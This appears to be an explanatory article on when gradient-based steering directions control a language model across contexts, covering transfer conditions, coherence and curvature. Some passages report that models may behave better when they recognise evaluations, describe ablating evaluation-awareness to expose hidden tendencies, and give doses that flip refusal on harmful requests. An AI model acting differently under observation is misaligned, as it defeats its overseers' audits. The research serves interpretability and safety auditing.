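# When local gradient directions control a language model's behavior across contexts

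## What it means for a gradient direction to control a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change while the model runs. The derivative of the output with respect to the activations gives the small change to them that would alter the output most. But the derivative is computed at one set of activations, so it only describes the model's behavior near that point. A change that pushes the model toward "yes" on one question might do the same on most questions or only on that one. Even on that question, the effect might fade or reverse as the change grows, before the answer changes.

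### From text to logits

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

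Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the vector a transformer keeps at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

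The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and this section uses the same sizes.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector inserted at layer 10 affects the final stream in two ways. It stays in the sum, and it changes the input of every later layer, which changes what those layers add. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) therefore writes the final residual stream as the stream at the insertion layer, plus the inserted vector, plus a remainder that collects everything the later layers add. The remainder is the only term that is hard to predict.

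After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next token using only the logits at the last position, which is the only position whose attention covers the whole input.

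For the question "Do snakes have eyelids?" (the correct answer is "no"), a convenient output measure is $m$, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If $m = -3$, the model gives "no" about twenty times the probability of "yes". *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses this kind of logit difference to score steering on yes/no questions.

The measure $m$ can rise even when a third answer, such as "it depends", becomes more likely than the two it compares. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Beyond Bias Scores* when they steered a model to reduce bias and tested it on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social stereotypes. On 20.8% of 1,500 questions whose text settled the answer, the model incorrectly switched to "unknown".

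### Gradients, Jacobians and backpropagation

Fix one layer and one token position. The gradient of $m$ there is a vector $g$ with one entry per dimension of the residual stream, and each entry is the rate at which $m$ changes as that coordinate grows. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation $h$,

$$m(h+\delta) = m(h) + g\cdot\delta + O(\|\delta\|^2),$$

where the last term is an error that grows roughly with the square of the length of $\delta$. Among all changes of a given small length, the one along $g$ raises $m$ fastest. So $g$ is the best "yes" direction for the snake question, as far as arbitrarily small steps go. It is a local direction, meaning a direction in activation space computed from derivatives at one context, where a context is an input text together with a token position.

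In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $g$ is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so to first order a random step moves $m$ about 1/64 as far as a step of the same length along $g$. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured a spread of 0.014 for the cosines between random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B, a somewhat wider open model. Beating a random vector is therefore an easy test for anything derived from a gradient.

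The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives saying how a small change in one layer's activations changes a later layer's. Between two layers of the example model it has 4,096 rows and as many columns, almost 17 million entries. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the chosen layer and position to the final layer at the last position, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the unembedding rows of the two answers. If the final rescaling acts as division by a constant $\sigma$, then

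$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, J^\top (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}).$$

The vector $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ is the direction that separates the two answers at the output, and $J^\top$ maps it back to the layer where the intervention will happen. The same $J$ can be used for any other pair of answers by replacing $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ with the corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix.

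Backpropagation computes these quantities. The model runs forward once and stores its activations. The algorithm then works backward from the output measure, at each layer multiplying the vector of sensitivities by the transpose of that layer's derivative matrix. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here. One backward pass yields the gradient of $m$ at every layer and position. A full Jacobian requires one backward pass per output dimension, 4,096 in the example, which is why many methods never build it. Li and colleagues needed only three passes per question, one for each answer option's logit.

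Every matrix in that backward product depends on the input. A different question changes the attention weights and which feed-forward units are active, so $J$ changes too. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, a Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with the particular use of that concept in the prompt.

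### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output. With $\hat v$ a vector of length one,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\, \hat v .$$

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, set $r$ to the median length of the activations at the layer, so that $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as a typical activation. This is a sensible way to state steering strength. Many papers give only a coefficient, which can mislead. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model with a coefficient of 15 and a Llama model with a coefficient of 10. The steering vectors were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the median change in the activation when, without steering, the prompt's examples demonstrated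 the task properly instead of in scrambled form.

For the snake question, suppose that $g$ has length 0.05 and a typical activation has length 100. Steering along $g$ should then give $m \approx -3 + 5\alpha$, so "yes" should tie with "no" at $\alpha = 0.6$. That push is more than half as long as the activation, and the derivative doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation holds that far.

Ablation removes the activation's component along a vector and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

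$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v .$$

The size of this edit depends on the input. If the activation on the snake question has a component of $+12$ along the "yes" direction, ablation should lower $m$ by 0.6. On a second question with the same gradient but a component of $-12$, ablation should raise $m$ by 0.6. The effects differ in sign because the components do, which requires no curvature in $m$.

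Li and colleagues point out that aligning their gradient-based direction with the gradient doesn't determine the sign or size of the effect, which also depends on the component already present. They multiply the component they subtract by a strength, which they set to 8 for their category-by-category results with a contrastive direction. At that strength, the edit reverses the component and makes it seven times as large instead of removing it.

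### Three claims about one direction

Someone who reports that a direction "makes the model say yes" could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest form of control is a first-order effect, in which $m$ starts to rise at one context as the activation moves along the direction. Any nonzero gradient has this property by construction, so a backward pass is enough to establish it without an intervention.

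Local control is the claim that steering along the direction, at a usable strength, makes the model answer "yes" to the snake question. Testing this requires running the model with the vector added. A usable strength is large enough to change the answer but small enough to keep the model coherent, and it may not exist. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 gave replies that were neither affirmative nor negative when the injected vectors were strong enough, but this did not happen at strength 2, which the main experiments used.

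A direction has global control over a model if it has its intended effect on most inputs of a stated kind, at a strength fixed in advance. A claim of global control needs to specify the kind of input and what share counts as "most". For example, a "yes" direction might be tested on English yes/no questions that the unsteered model answers with "no", by measuring the share of questions on which the answer changes. These questions must not have been used to find or choose the direction. An intervention transfers when it has its intended effect on such unused contexts.

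Two experiments tested something very close to the running example. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* added vectors for particular concepts to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A vector that simply made "yes" more likely would have looked like a success, so the paper also injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this check on a Qwen and a Llama model. Llama answered "no" to 19 questions by default, and steering raised the rate of "yes" on only one of them, "Do snakes have eyelids?", to 11.2%. Qwen's only exception was a question about whether it had a special interest in fruits, where the rate rose to 22.7%.

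Whether these vectors push toward "yes" in general depends on which questions are included. Someone who tested only the snake question on Llama would have concluded that they push weakly toward "yes", but the results on the other 18 questions contradict that. The same study also found far higher rates of "yes" on absurd questions that more closely resembled the original introspection prompt. The study used concept vectors, not gradients, but the same lesson applies to gradients.

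An average effect over many inputs does not establish global control either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Tübingen, finds that steering vectors work on average, but their effects vary between samples and are unreliable for many behaviors. Effects can also reverse. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a fixed vector, built to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B, that favored whichever answer was already more probable, so it helped when the model leaned toward the right answer and hurt otherwise. If a "yes" direction found on a question where the model already leaned toward "yes" behaved this way, it would make "no" more likely on the snake question.

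A logit difference can also shift without the answer changing. Luo and colleagues argue that audits should break "steering worked" into claims that can be tested separately. Their results support this, because on independent data the shift in the logit difference carried over in one of their models, but the improvement in answer accuracy did not carry over in any of the settings they had selected.

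### Where directions come from and who uses them

Global control does not require that a direction be a gradient at all, so the comparison has to include directions of other origins.

- A direction from a single prompt is a gradient, or a direction to which the Jacobian is especially sensitive, at that prompt alone.
- A direction from many contexts comes from an averaged Jacobian, the mean of the Jacobians computed at each of them.
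- A contrastive vector is the difference between the mean activations on two sets of examples, such as prompts that lead to "yes" and prompts that lead to "no".
- A learned vector is the product of optimization, which adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the steered model's output fits a target.

Attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributed to one output, come in when a researcher has to decide where to intervene.

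Researchers use these interventions to explain models as well as to change them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that if adding a direction consistently changes a behavior, that is evidence of causal influence. They add that it does not by itself reveal the mechanism, and that a direction found on one distribution of inputs may fail on another. Local control is enough to show that a direction can change one particular answer, but a researcher needs global control to say that the direction stands for "yes" in the model.

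Safety auditors generally need the stronger claim too. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being under evaluation, both in scenarios designed to tempt it and in longer audits. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that ablating such representations can bring out otherwise hidden malicious tendencies. But if the ablation worked on only half of the test transcripts, auditors could conclude little from good behavior on the other half, because the model might still have recognized the test.

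Developers have also planned to use steering in products. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a notice from Anthropic that it would use methods such as steering vectors to limit how much its model Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic also promised in the notice that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. It dropped the hidden version within 48 hours after heavy criticism, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such a safeguard has to work on requests that nobody has written yet and leave a much larger body of other requests alone, and derivatives from a handful of prompts cannot establish that it does either.

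## When a gradient from one input points the right way at another

Suppose a researcher computes the "yes" direction on the snake question and adds it while the model answers a different question. If the push is small enough that curvature doesn't matter, its effect depends only on the gradients at the two questions. The researcher can then use linear algebra to work out when one direction works for many inputs, and which direction works best on average.

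### The condition for a pair of inputs

Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of $m$ at context $x$, at a fixed layer, and let $v$ be a vector of length one. (In this section $\alpha$ is the plain length of the push, not a multiple of the typical activation length.) Adding $\alpha v$ at $x$ changes $m$ by

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha\, g(x)\cdot v .$$

A direction taken from another context $x_0$ is $v = g(x_0)/\|g(x_0)\|$, so

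$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha\,\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x_0)}{\|g(x_0)\|} = \alpha\,\|g(x)\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A small push along the snake direction therefore raises $m$ at $x$ only if $g(x)\cdot g(x_0)$ is positive. The condition is symmetric: if the snake direction works at $x$, the direction from $x$ works on the snake question, though perhaps not by the same amount.

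This condition is easy to meet, since two unrelated gradients have a positive dot product about half the time. The size of the cosine matters more, because it is the fraction of the best possible small-step effect at $x$ that the other input's gradient direction achieves. In the running example, a push of length 60 along the snake gradient should lift $m$ from $-3$ to 0. If a second question also starts at $-3$, and its gradient has the same length but a cosine of 0.3 with the snake gradient, the same push should raise $m$ there by only 0.9, which is too little to change the answer. To reach a tie, the push would have to be 200 long, twice the length of a typical activation, and the linear estimate is probably worthless at that length.

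### The best single direction for many inputs

Over a distribution of contexts, the mean first-order effect of a unit vector $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)\cdot v] = \bar g\cdot v, \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] .$$

The normalized mean gradient $\bar g/\|\bar g\|$ has the largest dot product with $\bar g$ of any unit vector, so pushing along it gives the largest mean change in $m$, which is $\|\bar g\|$ per unit of push. Contexts with longer gradients count for more in this mean, so a few very sensitive prompts can dominate it. Scaling every gradient to length one before averaging removes that problem, but the resulting direction maximizes the mean cosine with the gradients instead of the mean change in $m$.

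How good the best direction is depends on how far the gradients agree. The coherence ratio measures this:

$$C = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}\,g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2} .$$

$C$ is 1 when all gradients are identical and near 0 when they cancel. The numerator equals the average of $g(x)\cdot g(x')$ over independently drawn pairs of contexts, so $C$ is the transfer condition averaged over pairs and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its square root is the ratio of the mean effect of the best shared direction to the root-mean-square effect of steering each context along its own gradient. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, used the same ratio for gradients with respect to a network's weights, with one gradient per training example. They argue that a training step should also help on unseen examples if many training examples share its direction, but not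 if only one does. The same reasoning applies to steering, with contexts in place of training examples.

Suppose three contexts, A, B and C, have gradients $(2,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,1)$. A unit push along A's gradient changes $m$ by 2 at A, 1 at B and $-1$ at C. The mean gradient is $(2/3, 1)$, and a unit push along it changes $m$ by about 1.11, 2.22 and 0.28. The average effect rises from 0.67 to 1.20, and $m$ now increases at C. The coherence ratio is $(13/9)/(11/3) \approx 0.39$, so the shared direction does about 63% as well as steering each context along its own gradient.

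The gain at C is less impressive than it looks, because C helped to choose the direction. The mean of A and B alone changes $m$ at C by $-0.28$. The coherence ratio has the same weakness in small samples, since three of the nine pairs behind its numerator match a context with itself. If A, B and C are a sample from some larger population, a fairer estimate leaves those pairs out, and the ratio drops from 0.39 to 0.09. (Three completely unrelated gradients of equal length would score about 0.33 with the self-pairs included.)

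Now add a context D with gradient $(0,-2)$. The table shows the first-order effect of a unit push along three directions.

| Context | Gradient | Direction of A | Mean of A, B and C | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.79 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1.00 | 0.28 | −0.45 |
| D | (0, −2) | 0.00 | −1.66 | −0.89 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

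The mean of all four gradients has the highest average effect of any direction here, but it moves two of the four contexts, C and D, the wrong way. The mean of A, B and C has a lower average effect but fails only at D. No direction works on all four, because A requires a positive first coordinate, C requires the second coordinate to be larger than the first, and D requires the second to be negative. Someone who compared the candidates by average effect alone would pick the mean of all four and not see that it fails on half of the contexts.

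### A gradient is not yet a displacement

So far the gradient has served both as a derivative, which is a linear functional that maps a small displacement of the activation to a change in $m$, and as a steering vector, which is itself a displacement. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other, but "the direction that raises $m$ fastest" is defined only given a way to compare the lengths of steps in different directions.

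A change of coordinates makes the problem visible. Replace every activation $h$ by $Mh$, with $M$ an invertible matrix, and let the later layers undo the change before they compute anything. The model's outputs stay the same. A displacement $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$, while the gradient becomes $M^{-\top}g$, and their product doesn't change:

$$(M^{-\top}g)\cdot(M\delta) = g\cdot\delta .$$

Murphy and Brostow make this point about directions from averaged Jacobians. Only such products are intrinsic to the model, and the dot product of two gradients is not one of them. Take B and C from the example, whose gradients have a dot product of $+1$, and let $M$ double the second coordinate of every activation. The second coordinate of each gradient halves, so the gradients become $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$ and their dot product becomes $-0.5$. B's gradient now points the wrong way at C, although the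 model computes the same function. This happens because a step along B's gradient is a physically different step in the two coordinate systems. Both the transfer condition and the coherence ratio (which falls from 0.39 to 0.29 for A, B and C) therefore depend on how we choose to measure length.

For transformers, the choice is less arbitrary than this suggests. Murphy and Brostow point out that each block divides the residual stream vector by its length before using it. With the common version of this normalization, a later layer can exactly absorb a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) combined with a uniform rescaling. These changes preserve angles, so the angles between gradients in a given model have a definite meaning.

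I don't think that fully settles the matter of length, though.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a step of length 10 may be routine along one direction and far outside the model's normal range along another. We can instead measure steps relative to this variation. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the best displacement on that measure is proportional to $\Sigma\bar g$ instead of $\bar g$, and it is the same step in every coordinate system. Murphy and Brostow use this kind of covariance weighting to compare models in a way that doesn't depend on coordinates.

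### Two precedents from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers ran into both the sign problem and the length problem years before anyone steered a chatbot.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier's output for a class such as "zebra" depends on a concept such as stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and called the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. For each zebra picture they then computed $g(x)\cdot v$, the derivative of the zebra logit along that vector. Their score for the concept is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

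This score measures how often a direction points the right way, which an average hides. In the four-context example, the mean of A, B and C scores 0.75 and the mean of all four scores 0.5, even though the mean of all four has the larger average effect. But the score ignores the size of each effect, so the 0.28 at C counts as much as the 2.22 at B. It also uses only derivatives, so it doesn't test a larger push. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

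Later work found problems with the vector itself. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors from the widely used linear classifiers can produce arbitrary scores because they pick up noise along with the concept. In a controlled test on synthetic birds, noise in one network made the "wing" concept's overall influence appear negative when it was actually positive. This is partly the functional-versus-displacement problem again, because a classifier's weights describe how to read a concept off the activations, which may differ from how the activations move when the concept appears. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the vector as a random quantity for a related reason, since it varies with the examples used to compute it.

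Universal adversarial perturbations are closer to steering because they are an actual intervention, though on pixels instead of activations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for one faint pattern that changes a classifier's label on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and, whenever the current pattern fails on one, adds the smallest extra change that carries that image across the decision boundary, then shrinks the pattern back to the permitted size. Patterns computed from 10,000 images, with no pixel changed by more than 10 out of 255, changed the label on 78–94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network.

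Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. For each image, the smallest change that flips the label is perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary, so it serves as the gradient. They stacked these vectors and found that most of them lie in a space of few dimensions. A random vector from the span of the leading 100 directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random vector of the same length. The optimized pattern changed 85% at that length, which is about 4% of the length of a typical image. A perturbation computed for a single image did much worse than the optimized pattern. So did the sum of the single-image perturbations, which was the 
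closest thing in the experiment to a mean gradient, so a direction that is good on average is not necessarily the one that flips the most labels.

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed a universal perturbation directly from derivatives. They stacked the Jacobians of an early layer for 64 images and searched for the single input change that most disturbs that layer across all of them. The best pattern fooled one network on 60% of the 50,000 images. Their method also lets the user choose how to measure length, with one norm to limit the change to the pixels and another to measure the disturbance to the layer.

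These fooling rates give some support to the idea of shared directions, but they overstate how well steering can be expected to work. An attack succeeds with any wrong label, so two images only need to respond strongly, even if they respond in different ways. For A, B and C with ordinary lengths, a search for the strongest response would maximize the mean of $(g\cdot v)^2$ and choose roughly $(0.85, 0.53)$, which changes $m$ by 1.70, 1.90 and $-0.32$. The change at C is in the wrong direction, but it still adds to the mean because squaring removes the sign. Steering the model towards "yes" requires the responses to agree in sign as well.

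### How well gradients agree across prompts

In a language model, gradients from different prompts always agree at the final hidden state, the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. The gap between two answers' log-probabilities is a linear function of this vector (*MetaSteer*, 2026), so the gradient of $m$ there is $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ for every prompt, and the coherence ratio is exactly 1. Any disagreement at an earlier layer comes from the computation between that layer and the final hidden state.

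Some of that agreement survives further back, at least for narrow tasks. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) studied questions about social norms with answers labeled A, B and C. It took the gradients of the three pairwise logit differences just before the answer and pooled them over many training prompts to find a fixed subspace. Depending on the model, the subspace needed between 4 and 16 dimensions to capture 90% of the squared length of gradients from validation prompts. Sixteen dimensions out of 4,096 would capture only about 0.4% of a random vector's squared length, so this is strong evidence of shared structure. The agreement is not perfect, though. Two dimensions would have been enough if every prompt had the same gradients, because one of the three differences is the sum of the other two. Gradients that share a subspace can also have opposite signs, since $g$ and $-g$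 lie on the same line.

In the same experiment, the part of a steering vector outside this subspace had little effect. On average, 15% of a contrastive vector's squared length lay inside the subspace. The part outside, which held the other 85%, produced about 1% of the steering effect, and its effect stayed near zero even when it was rescaled to the original vector's full length. The first-order approximation therefore worked well in this task at a steering strength used in practice.

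For broader text, the most direct measurements come from Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They fix a direction $v$ in a middle layer and test whether a small push along it changes the final layer the same way across contexts. Their measure, context coherence, is the length of the mean response divided by the mean length of the responses. It resembles the square root of $C$, but uses the whole final-layer response instead of one output measure. If it equals 1, the responses all point the same way, and the first-order effect on any fixed logit difference never changes sign (ignoring the final rescaling). A low value is less conclusive, since responses can differ in many respects and still move the logit difference between "yes" and "no" in the same direction.

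Ostrow and colleagues tested four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They chose directions using Wikipedia articles and measured coherence on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. Directions from the averaged Jacobian (the J-lens) were consistently more coherent than random ones in all four models. Coherence fell steadily from the strongest direction to the fiftieth, most steeply in the largest model. So some directions have similar effects across quite different kinds of English text, but they are few, and random directions are an easy baseline to beat.

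Ostrow and colleagues also built a small artificial task in which the amount of agreement between gradients is known. A hidden variable takes one of two values, and a visible key sometimes reverses the symbol that reveals it. Suppose the gradient is $g$ with probability $(1+\psi)/2$ and $-g$ otherwise. The mean gradient is then $\psi g$, context coherence is $\psi$, and the coherence ratio is $\psi^2$. At $\psi = 0.75$, one of the settings they used, the ratio is 0.56 and one input in eight still moves the wrong way. The optimal predictor for the task followed this rule. A two-layer transformer trained on the task followed it only loosely, with coherence well above zero at $\psi = 0$ and below the predicted values at the other settings. They suggest that transformers may be biased toward processing that doesn't depend on context. That would help steering, though a toy model is weak evidence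 for it.

Agreement across inputs also seems to depend on the layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) added learned steering vectors to a model and compared the change in the hidden state on each input with the average change. The cosine similarity between the two was lowest in the middle layers and rose toward the last layers. These are effects of adding vectors of finite size, not gradients, but the pattern fits the limiting case at the output.

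Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, used the mean gradient itself for interventions. For a sentence that continues with "she", they computed the gradient of the model's loss with "she" as the correct next word, subtracted the gradient with "he" as the correct word, and averaged these differences over many sentences. Up to sign, each difference is the gradient of the logit difference between the two words, so the average is $\bar g$ for a measure just like $m$. They tested it on held-out examples in ten models and 15 tasks, limiting the intervention strength so that general language modeling barely suffered. The mean gradient shifted the target's probability about twice as much as a contrastive vector did when they selected the layer for each task. Without layer selection, this advantage largely disappeared.

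The effects were among the largest for tasks involving gender and facts about countries and continents, and small for those involving emotion and the language of the text. A low score could mean that the gradients agree poorly, but it could also come from short gradients or from the limit on strength. Because the score is a change in mean probability, even a large one doesn't show how many individual sentences moved the wrong way.

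## What happens when the step is large

The gradient changes as the activation moves, and the first-order estimate ignores this. The next term of the expansion accounts for it:

$$m(h+\alpha v) = m(h) + \alpha\, g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v + O(\alpha^3).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. The curvature of $m$ along $v$ is $v^\top H v$, the rate at which the slope changes as the push grows.

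Suppose the slope is 2 and the curvature is $-1$, so that the effect of the push is $2\alpha - \alpha^2/2$. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the effect is 0.72, close to the linear prediction of 0.8. At $\alpha = 2$ the effect peaks at 2, half the linear prediction of 4. At $\alpha = 4$ it is back to zero, and any larger push lowers $m$ below its starting value.

For the snake question, the linear estimate was $-3 + 5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is again the size of the push in multiples of a typical activation length. If the curvature were $-5$, $m$ would instead follow $-3 + 5\alpha - 2.5\alpha^2$, which never rises above $-0.5$. No push in this direction would then produce a "yes", even though it is the best direction for small steps.

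Differences in curvature can also make transfer fail. Suppose a second context has the same gradient as the first example, and so a slope of 2, but a curvature of $-4$. The effect there is $2\alpha - 2\alpha^2$, which equals $-4$ at $\alpha = 2$, the best strength for the first context. The same push therefore has opposite effects in the two contexts, even though their gradients are identical.

A researcher can check for this with little extra compute by recomputing the gradient with the vector added. If the slope along $v$ has shrunk or changed sign, the linear estimate has failed at that strength.

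### Where the curvature comes from

If we freeze the normalization factors, attention weights and feed-forward gates at their values on one input, the rest of a transformer is a linear map plus constants. So all the curvature in the logits comes from changes in those three. If we measure a probability instead of a logit, the output softmax adds more curvature.

Normalization limits how much of a large vector later layers receive. If an activation of length $r$ is perpendicular to $\hat v$ and we add $\alpha r \hat v$, then dividing by the new length gives a component of $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ along $\hat v$ and shrinks everything else by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. These values are 0.51 and 0.86 at $\alpha = 0.6$, and 0.95 and 0.32 at $\alpha = 3$. Increasing $\alpha$ fivefold therefore less than doubles the component along $\hat v$, while the activation's information about the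 question falls to about a third of its unsteered size. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the output at the steered position is the same for every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a transformer's token probabilities in this limit.

Attention uses a softmax to turn scores into weights, so a large change in scores can move nearly all the weight from one position to another. If two earlier positions have equal scores, each gets half the weight. A push that opens a gap of 5 between the scores changes the weights to 99.3% and 0.7%, and pushing further changes almost nothing. The more important case for gradients is when one position already has 99.3% of the weight. The derivative there is about 1/38 of its value at an even split, even though a large push could still move the attention elsewhere.

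A feed-forward unit that is switched off has almost no gradient. Suppose the unit needs an input above zero to switch on and currently gets $-2$. If a push of strength $\alpha$ raises that input by $\alpha$, the unit stays off until $\alpha = 2$ and then starts to add its own vector to the residual stream. In many current models, each unit also multiplies two linear functions of its input. A push shifts both factors, so their product contains a term in $\alpha^2$.

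The last source is the conversion of logits into probabilities. With only two answers, the probability $p$ of "yes" has slope $p(1-p)$ with respect to $m$. This slope is 0.045 at $m=-3$ and 0.25 at a tie, so a gradient of the probability taken on the snake question understates the slope at a tie by a factor of more than five.

With three or more answers, a probability can also rise and then fall as the step grows, even if every logit changes linearly with the step size. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves this for a simplified model in which the vocabulary splits into separate concepts. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ in the contexts that supplied the positive examples for the steering vector, minus its average in the negative ones. Steering with strength $\alpha$ makes the probability of $z$ proportional to $p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$. The probability of $z$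 grows only while $M(z)$ exceeds the probability-weighted average of $M$ over all tokens, and that average rises with $\alpha$.

For example, let "no", "yes" and "definitely" start at 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "yes" reaches 62% at $\alpha = 3.4$ but falls to 20% at $\alpha = 6$, where "definitely" has 80%. Throughout, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rises by exactly $\alpha$. In the paper's model, tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller $\alpha$ than those inside it, and where each peak occurs depends on the context. This suggests choosing $\alpha$ separately for each prompt. The paper checks its predictions on eleven language models.

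### Measured curves of effect against strength

Published curves are hard to compare because their horizontal axes differ. *Genesis Steering* (2026) steers refusal with vectors scaled to length one, so its doses are absolute steps, and then converts those doses back to coefficients on the original contrastive vectors. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the median prompt in the model Tülu-3-8B flipped at between 0.82 and 2.46 times the original vector, depending on which vector the experiment used. Most of that spread came from the vectors' lengths, which ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, while the absolute step needed for a flip varied little. Comparing raw coefficients would have made the longer vectors look more efficient because of their length rather than their direction.

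Even in consistent units, the effect of increasing steering strength varies by trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of a model acting as an agent. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength up to a sharp cliff. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse. At higher strengths, the model's formatting became unstable before its behavior settled into a new pattern, so testing only an intermediate strength would have led to the wrong conclusion about the direction. For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only suppressed asking the user, without replacing it with another action.

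The paper also argues that coherence depends on the direction of the push, not only its size, because the model stayed coherent at a multiplier of 3 with the autonomy vector but not with the deference vector. However, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long (28.5 against 10.6), so the difference in coherence could be due to size alone.

Shih and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, using vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions ranged from $-0.316$ to 0.085. A very large push can therefore do more than disrupt the model, though they found that this selectivity depended on the model. They also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only if they subtracted late, at depths where the comparison directions also began to affect the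 answer. The effect therefore depends on the vector staying in the residual stream through many later layers, where the sources of curvature can alter its effect.

Another test kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label. A vector that seems to control a task may therefore partly push the model toward a particular word.

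Large steps have side effects that a logit difference at one position can't measure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked response length and how natural the steered text was according to the unsteered model. With one method, steering toward compassion lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at a coefficient of 4. Two other methods kept responses at or below the baseline length, and steering toward honesty left length stable.

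Simple statistics of the vector also don't predict a good steering strength. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating positive and negative activations and how well steering worked, and concluded that such measurements can't be used to choose coefficients in advance.

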